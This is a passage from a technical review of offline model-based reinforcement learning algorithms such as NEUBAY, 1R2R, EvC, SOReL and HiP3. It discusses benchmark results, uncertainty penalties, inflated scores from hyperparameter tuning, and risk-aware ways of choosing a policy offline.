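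Small differences in this table mean little. The scores for the other algorithms come from earlier papers, which trained for one to three million updates, while NEUBAY trained for two million. NEUBAY's results also varied more between runs. On walker2d-medium it averaged 106.4 with a standard deviation of 23.0, while VIPO averaged 93.1 with a standard deviation of 1.8. Someone who can deploy only one trained policy might reasonably prefer VIPO there.

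NEUBAY's largest loss is on AntMaze, a set of maze tasks that give a reward only at the goal. RAMBO also did poorly there. NEUBAY scored 74.4 on one of the small mazes but almost nothing on the two large ones, where LEQ scored about 60. The failed policies stayed near the start or ran into walls, which Ni and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of exploring without rewards and of modelling contact with walls. LEQ is pessimistic, as it trains its critic towards the lower part of the range of possible returns, so some kinds of pessimism work in these mazes. Others do not, since CBOP and MOBILE scored zero in one set of published runs, though MOBILE reached 28.9 in another.

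### Adding the penalty back

The comparison with other algorithms changes many things at once. In a cleaner test, Ni and colleagues subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the predicted rewards and kept the rest of NEUBAY the same. They scaled the penalty so that λ is the amount subtracted when disagreement is at the dataset's average level. The averages below leave out five datasets on which NEUBAY scored close to zero.

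| Benchmark | λ = 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit, 3 datasets | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze, 4 datasets | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On D4RL locomotion, a light penalty barely changed the average and a heavy one lowered it a lot. These robots typically receive a reward of less than 5 per step, so at λ = 5 the penalty outweighs the reward even for familiar actions. On the other benchmarks, every penalty lowered the average.

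The separate D4RL datasets look much less uniform.

| Dataset | λ = 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-random | 37.0 | 35.6 | 32.7 | 19.3 | 1.2 |
| hopper-random | 24.5 | 48.2 | 40.1 | 31.6 | 18.8 |
| walker2d-random | 34.1 | 33.0 | 34.2 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 72.1 | 72.0 | 70.1 | 63.5 | 52.1 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 110.6 | 110.9 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 28.8 |
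| walker2d-medium-replay | 99.3 | 87.4 | 93.5 | 86.7 | 72.8 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 78.6 | 77.5 | 70.7 | 59.8 | 54.6 |
| hopper-medium | 54.2 | 52.2 | 105.8 | 74.0 | 64.8 |
| walker2d-medium | 106.4 | 96.6 | 77.9 | 93.6 | 81.9 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 109.4 | 107.7 | 112.7 | 110.3 | 96.4 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 114.8 | 114.4 | 113.5 | 110.3 | 110.1 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 120.6 | 121.5 | 116.2 | 109.3 | 107.4 |

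At λ = 0.2, the score on hopper-medium almost doubles, from 54.2 to 105.8, but the average over the other 11 datasets falls from 82.5 to 78.1. The useful range of λ is also narrow. On hopper-medium, λ = 0.04 has no benefit and λ = 1 loses most of the gain, but on hopper-random, 0.04 is the best of the five values.

Heavy penalties do the most harm on random data and the least on medium-expert data. This makes sense if a strong penalty mainly keeps the policy near recorded behaviour, which works well only when that behaviour is good.

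These results weaken the claim that offline learning needs an uncertainty penalty to perform well. They fit the view that penalties in earlier algorithms partly compensated for errors at the ends of short rollouts, which long rollouts reduce without a penalty. But a penalty can still help on particular datasets. Choosing the best of the five λ values for each D4RL dataset would give an average of 86.8, higher than VIPO's. That average is somewhat inflated because the same scores are used to choose λ and to compute the average, and an offline user could not choose λ this way. However, Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings with λ = 0 and did not retune them for each penalty, which biases the average downwards.

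### How much of this is adaptation?

NEUBAY might succeed because its policy adapts, because its rollouts are long, or for both reasons. Ni and colleagues tested a version whose policy takes only the current state as input.

| Benchmark | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| Adroit, 3 datasets | 42.2 | 36.4 |
| AntMaze, 4 datasets | 43.2 | 1.3 |

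Removing memory lowered the overall D4RL locomotion score only because of hopper-medium-replay, where the score fell from 110.6 to 47.2. Across the other 11 datasets, the version without memory did slightly better. Adaptation therefore explains little of NEUBAY's success with these robots, while rollout length explains a great deal. The small role of adaptation is consistent with what Ghosh and colleagues had found. Ni and colleagues suggest that a single observation may often be enough to tell which model applies.

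Memory is essential in AntMaze. Ni and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about the layout of the maze. Another possible reason is that the goal moves within a small area and the robot cannot see it. Memory would help the robot search that area even if its model were perfect.

Ensemble size also mattered. The average score on D4RL locomotion was 71.6 with 20 networks instead of 100, and 65.9 with five.

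### Exploring where failure is dangerous

In the bandit, a bad pull loses half a point on average, and the agent can then return to the known arm. Suppose instead that, under the models, the unseen arm has a 90% chance of yielding 0.99 per pull and a 10% chance of breaking the machine on the first pull, which ends the episode with nothing. Trying the arm returns 89 on average, compared with 50 for the known arm, so a Bayesian agent tries it. In its worst tenth of episodes it earns nothing, while an agent that stayed with the known arm would earn about 41 in its worst tenth. Memory doesn't help, because the agent discovers the danger only when the episode ends, as when a hopper falls while testing a new gait.

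The Bayesian agent behaves correctly here, because its objective is to maximise the average return. A user who cares about the worst episodes needs a different objective. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for settings that allow adaptation after deployment, and suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical. Their experiments measure only average returns, so the results do not show how large such a penalty should be or how NEUBAY compares with 1R2R in the worst tenth of episodes.

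Adaptation also depends on the ensemble. Ghosh and colleagues tested agents that had to find the one unlocked door among four, and found that an adaptive policy often succeeded when only one of its five value functions was right. If none of the models allows for what happens, the policy has no correct hypothesis to switch to. NEUBAY's memory also starts empty in every episode, so a deployed robot would repeat its tests, and their risks, each time.

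Rigter and colleagues' earlier Bayes-adaptive method combines memory with risk aversion. A policy with both could explore where mistakes do little harm and act cautiously elsewhere, but no one has scaled that method to tasks like the hopper.

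## Choosing the degree of caution without testing the policy

Most of these algorithms require the user to choose a degree of caution, such as the penalty weight λ in MOPO, the threshold in MOReL or α in 1R2R. Researchers have usually trained policies at several values, run them in the simulator, and published the best score. A hospital with only patient records can't safely do this, because it would have to try each policy on patients. Avoiding that risk is a main reason to use offline learning.

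### How tuning inflates a score

For 1R2R, Rigter and colleagues tried all six combinations of two rollout lengths (one or five steps) and three values of α (0.9, 0.7 and 0.5), then picked the best one for each dataset. NEUBAY has no penalty weight, but Ni and colleagues picked two other settings for each dataset.

Tuning raises published scores partly because the chosen setting suits the dataset and partly because the tests are noisy. The next table gives an invented example for 1R2R's six combinations.

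| Setting | True average | Measured average |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.9, one step | 72 | 70 |
| α = 0.9, five steps | 70 | 79 |
| α = 0.7, one step | 71 | 66 |
| α = 0.7, five steps | 68 | 71 |
| α = 0.5, one step | 66 | 69 |
| α = 0.5, five steps | 64 | 59 |

The researcher publishes a score of 79 for a setting whose true score is 70, and misses the setting whose true score is 72. An offline user who picks a setting at random gets 68.5 on average. The published score is 10.5 points higher than that, with 1.5 points coming from a better setting and 9 from noise. This is the same effect as model exploitation, except that the choice is among settings rather than actions.

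The inflation grows with the number of settings. Suppose that all of an algorithm's settings are equally good and that each measured score has a standard error of 5. If the same runs are used to choose a setting and to report its score, picking the best on the noisy tasks adds, on average, 6.3 points for 1R2R with its six combinations, 5.1 for RAMBO with four settings, 2.8 for CQL with two and nothing for TD3+BC with one. Fresh runs of the chosen setting would remove this bias, but not the benefit of having tested in the real environment. Fewer settings were tested for CQL than for 1R2R, so tuning is unlikely to explain CQL's lead on the robots in the wind.

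### Counting the test episodes

*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) proposes a four-step procedure for showing how an algorithm's score depends on the number of test episodes. The range allowed for each setting must be the same on every dataset.

1. Draw 20 combinations of settings at random from the allowed ranges and train a policy with each.
2. Run every policy for many episodes and store the returns.
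3. Pick eight of the policies at random and simulate a tuner that sees one stored return at a time. The tuner is a bandit algorithm that favours policies with a high average so far or few tests.
4. After each episode, record the true average return of the policy that the tuner rates highest. Repeat steps 3 and 4 500 times and average the results.

The resulting curve starts at the score a user can expect after very few tests and, as the number of tests grows, approaches the kind of score papers usually publish.

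Jackson and colleagues compared ten algorithms on nine datasets, three for locomotion and six for a robotic hand, a kitchen and mazes. No algorithm did well on all nine. ReBRAC, a model-free method that keeps the policy near the recorded actions, ranked first on five datasets for at least one number of tests run by the tuner, and IQL did so on four. On the six datasets outside locomotion, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth or beat plain imitation, however many tests the tuner ran.

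These rankings differ sharply from those on D4RL locomotion, where model-based methods often lead. Jackson and colleagues partly blame settings that earlier researchers had tuned for locomotion. The policy learner also mattered. When they kept MOPO's model but trained the policy with ReBRAC, it beat the other model-based methods on six of the nine datasets. They did not test 1R2R.

More tests sometimes led to a worse choice. On hopper-medium, some ReBRAC policies, which Jackson and colleagues call distractor policies, had a lower average return than the best ones but a higher maximum. Suppose that a steady policy always returns 80, while a distractor returns 100 with probability 0.3 and 40 otherwise, for an average of 58. If the tuner runs each policy for one episode, it chooses the distractor 30% of the time. With five distractors, it chooses one of them 83% of the time. Testing the same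 policies repeatedly corrects the mistake.

A user who wants to guard against the worst episodes needs even more test episodes. For normally distributed returns, estimating CVaR at 0.1 takes nearly four times as many episodes as estimating the mean to the same precision.

The model can also include information from the simulator. Jackson and colleagues note that earlier model-based methods copied the target environment's rules for ending an episode, so the learner did not have to discover what counts as a fall. They did the same to keep their results comparable, but advise against it in future work.

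### Choosing among finished policies

*An Offline Risk-aware Policy Selection Method for Bayesian Markov Decision Processes* (Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel, 2021) uses the risk measure to select a policy rather than to train one. Its method, Exploitation versus Caution (EvC), picks from a fixed set the policy with the best risk-adjusted return over the models that are plausible given the data. A version for problems with few states and known rewards appeared in the proceedings of the *Journées Francophones sur la Planification, la Décision et l'Apprentissage* (2022).

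1. For each state and action, count how often each next state followed. Combined with a uniform prior, the counts give a posterior distribution over the transition probabilities. With five states and a single recorded transition, the next state in that transition gets an expected probability of 2/6, and the other four get 1/6 each.
2. Take the most likely model and a few models drawn from the posterior. Find the best policy in each of them for several discount factors between 0.2 and 0.9. A low discount factor makes a policy plan only a few steps ahead, so it relies less on the model.
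3. Evaluate every policy in many more models from the posterior, this time always with a discount factor of 0.9. Stop when the estimate of the chosen quantile is precise enough.
4. Pick the policy with the highest value at risk, CVaR or mean across these models.

Suppose one policy is worth 90, 88, 85, 84, 80, 78, 30 and 20 in eight sampled models, and another is worth 70, 69, 68, 67, 66, 65, 62 and 60. The means are 69.4 and 65.9, so a user who maximises the mean picks the first policy. CVaR at 0.25 averages the two lowest values, which gives 25 and 61, so a user who maximises CVaR picks the second.

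Each of these values is an average over the environment's randomness, so EvC is averse only to uncertainty about the model. Each model also stays the same for the whole episode, so caution does not compound as it does in 1R2R. If the posterior is correct, there is about a 74% probability that the chosen policy's true value is at least its estimated 0.25 quantile, minus a small tolerance.

Angelotti and colleagues tested EvC on two five-state problems, Ring and Chain, and on seven icy 8 × 8 grids with holes that trap the agent. A random policy collected the data. Across repeated datasets of the same size, EvC's worst result was almost always better than the other methods' worst. Its median result was higher than that of planning in the most likely model on both Ring and Chain, but only the Chain difference was statistically significant. On the grids, its advantage was greatest with very little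 data.

The degree of caution made no significant difference on average in the tests, which compared value at risk, CVaR and the plain mean. The mean seemed to do best overall. Most of EvC's benefit therefore seems to come from evaluating policies in many plausible models instead of one.

MOPO and MOReL did badly in these tests, even though Angelotti and colleagues gave them the model's true errors. The comparison put MOPO at a disadvantage because its penalty weight was γ/(1 − γ) times the highest possible value, while MOPO's proof requires only γ times that value. With γ = 0.9, the penalty was ten times as large as necessary.

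This form of EvC does not scale to the hopper because it solves and evaluates many models. A later version takes its candidates from existing algorithms, so a user could in principle apply it to 1R2R policies trained at different values of α. In the tests in *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020), matching the selection rule to the score the user cares about worked better than ranking policies by point estimates or confidence intervals of their value.

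### Predicting the true return offline

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to neural networks with two related methods, SOReL and TOReL. Like NEUBAY, SOReL trains a policy with memory to maximise the average return over an ensemble, without a penalty. It also predicts the policy's true return. TOReL tunes other algorithms.

The ensemble is useful for prediction only if its disagreement matches its actual errors. Fellows and colleagues measure this with the posterior information loss, or PIL, which is the average divergence between the true dynamics and the models. For Gaussian networks it is the sum of two parts:

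- E, the squared error of the ensemble's average prediction, divided by twice the predicted variance.
- V, the squared distance of the separate networks from that average, divided by the same amount.

If the average prediction is off by 0.1 and the predicted standard deviation is 0.1, E is 0.5. If the networks differ from their average by about 0.1, V is also 0.5 and the ensemble is well calibrated. If they differ by only 0.02, V is 0.02 and the ensemble is far too confident.

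SOReL uses these quantities as follows.

1. Choose the model's settings and the number of networks to make the PIL small while keeping E and V about equal.
2. Train a policy inside the ensemble for each combination of the remaining settings.
3. Run each policy in models drawn from the ensemble and keep the one with the highest median return. The median is also the forecast of its true return, and the spread of returns indicates how reliable the forecast is.

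Fellows and colleagues fixed the settings in step 1 to save computation, so their published experiments test only part of the procedure.

They also prove that the shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

2R_max · (maximum over policies of √(1 − exp(−PIL/(1 − γ)))),

where R_max is the largest possible shortfall. With γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if the PIL is below about 0.003. It also has to hold for the policy with the largest PIL, whereas SOReL estimates E from recorded data. A model can be accurate there and wrong where the new policy goes.

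SOReL therefore depends on broad data. For its main tests, Fellows and colleagues collected their own datasets with varied behaviour and wide coverage. They compared SOReL's forecasts with those of fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates a fixed policy's value from recorded transitions by bootstrapping. On halfcheetah, the average error in return was 120 for SOReL and 470 for fitted Q-evaluation; on hopper, the errors were 70 and 550 respectively. The halfcheetah figures exclude small datasets for which the gap between E and V had already indicated that SOReL's forecast was unreliable. With little data, SOReL's forecasts tended to be too low.

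The median is a questionable forecast for anyone worried about rare failures. If 60% of simulated episodes return 90 and the rest end in a fall and return 0, the median is 90 but CVaR at 0.25 is 0. Fellows and colleagues chose the median because extreme models have little influence on it, but they note a lower quantile would also be valid.

TOReL trains an existing algorithm with each combination of settings, runs the resulting policies in the ensemble, and picks the policy with the highest predicted return. The predictions therefore only need to rank the settings correctly. The table gives correlations between predicted and true returns across settings. The first three datasets are Fellows and colleagues' own, and the others come from D4RL.

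| Dataset | MOPO | MOReL | ReBRAC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah, full replay | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| hopper, full replay | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| walker2d, full replay | −0.68 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| hopper-medium | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 1.00 | −0.53 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Including two tasks with a robotic hand, the correlation was strong and statistically significant in 18 of 28 cases. The failures matter because the user has no warning of them in the predicted returns. MOReL's −0.53 is statistically significant, so on that dataset the settings with higher predicted returns tended to perform worse. (MOPO's −0.68 is not significant.)

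One likely cause is that tuning can exploit a model just as a policy can. Weaker caution often raises the predicted return even when it lowers the true return. In Kidambi and colleagues' hopper test, the version of MOReL without a threshold had the highest return in its own model, but its true return was 22% below that of the best version. TOReL scores all policies in a common ensemble, which makes the comparison fairer but does not remove errors that the networks share.

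Even so, TOReL did at least as well as four other offline selection methods on every dataset in that comparison. Fellows and colleagues also measured how much real interaction Jackson and colleagues' tuner needed to match TOReL when tuning ReBRAC. It needed 16,000 samples on halfcheetah and 36,000 on hopper, and it never matched TOReL on walker2d within its budget. If a sample is one step, 16,000 samples make up only 16 full halfcheetah episodes. That many are easy to collect in a simulator, but collecting them could be unacceptable with a patient or an expensive machine.

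### Adjusting caution during deployment

If some interaction is allowed, the user can postpone choosing the degree of caution. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes HiP3, an algorithm that prepares policies that differ in caution and chooses among them online.

1. Offline, train policies on two separate objectives, the predicted reward and a certainty score exp(−u/1.5), where u is the model's uncertainty. Aim for a range of balances between the two.
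2. Put the results in a pool, and drop any policy that another one beats on both objectives.
3. During deployment, let a bandit algorithm choose one of the highest-ranked policies at every step, based on the current state. Keep training the chosen policy on the new data.

The motivating experiments show why the degree of caution might have to be chosen online. The most pessimistic policy in the pool did best when the online task had the same dynamics and rewards as the data, but the most optimistic did best when both had changed. The same reversal appeared in four settings with different tasks and data quality. An offline dataset contains no information about future changes, so offline tuning could not have determined which policy to use. HiP3 had the highest average performance of the compared methods on both kinds of task.

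The paper also argues that training with several values of λ can miss useful balances between the two objectives. If three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), no weighted sum ranks the (4, 4) policy first. But a policy that randomises between the other two can average (5, 5), so the objection applies only where the policy network can't represent such mixtures.

HiP3 is less suitable where a single failure could do serious harm, because it has to try policies in the real environment, including optimistic ones. Its bandit also learns from the immediate reward, so it does not directly penalise a policy for a fall that happens several steps later.

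### Is α easier to set than a penalty weight?

In one respect, 1R2R's α is easier to choose than MOPO's λ. MOPO multiplies an uncertainty measured in the units of the state by λ and subtracts the result from the reward, so the right λ changes whenever either scale changes. α is a fraction, and doubling every reward changes neither the order of 1R2R's candidate states nor, therefore, the sampling. Rigter and colleagues used the same three values of α for currency trading, HIV treatment and robots, while Lu and colleagues' searches for MOPO selected values of λ from 0.2 to 39. MOBILE's β shares much of this advantage because it multiplies a standard deviation of values, which scales with the rewards.

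The user still has to choose α, and its best value ranged from 0.5 to 0.9 for the same target on the robots exposed to wind. The level in EvC is easier to interpret, because 0.25 means the worst quarter of plausible models.

A user could therefore train 1R2R at several values of α, including α = 1, to produce candidate policies, then run each policy in networks not used to train it and compare the policies on their worst tenth of predicted episodes. Neither Angelotti and colleagues nor Fellows and colleagues tested 1R2R this way. The comparison would also require models to predict whole episodes accurately, up to 1,000 steps on the hopper, whereas 1R2R uses such models for at most five steps at a time.
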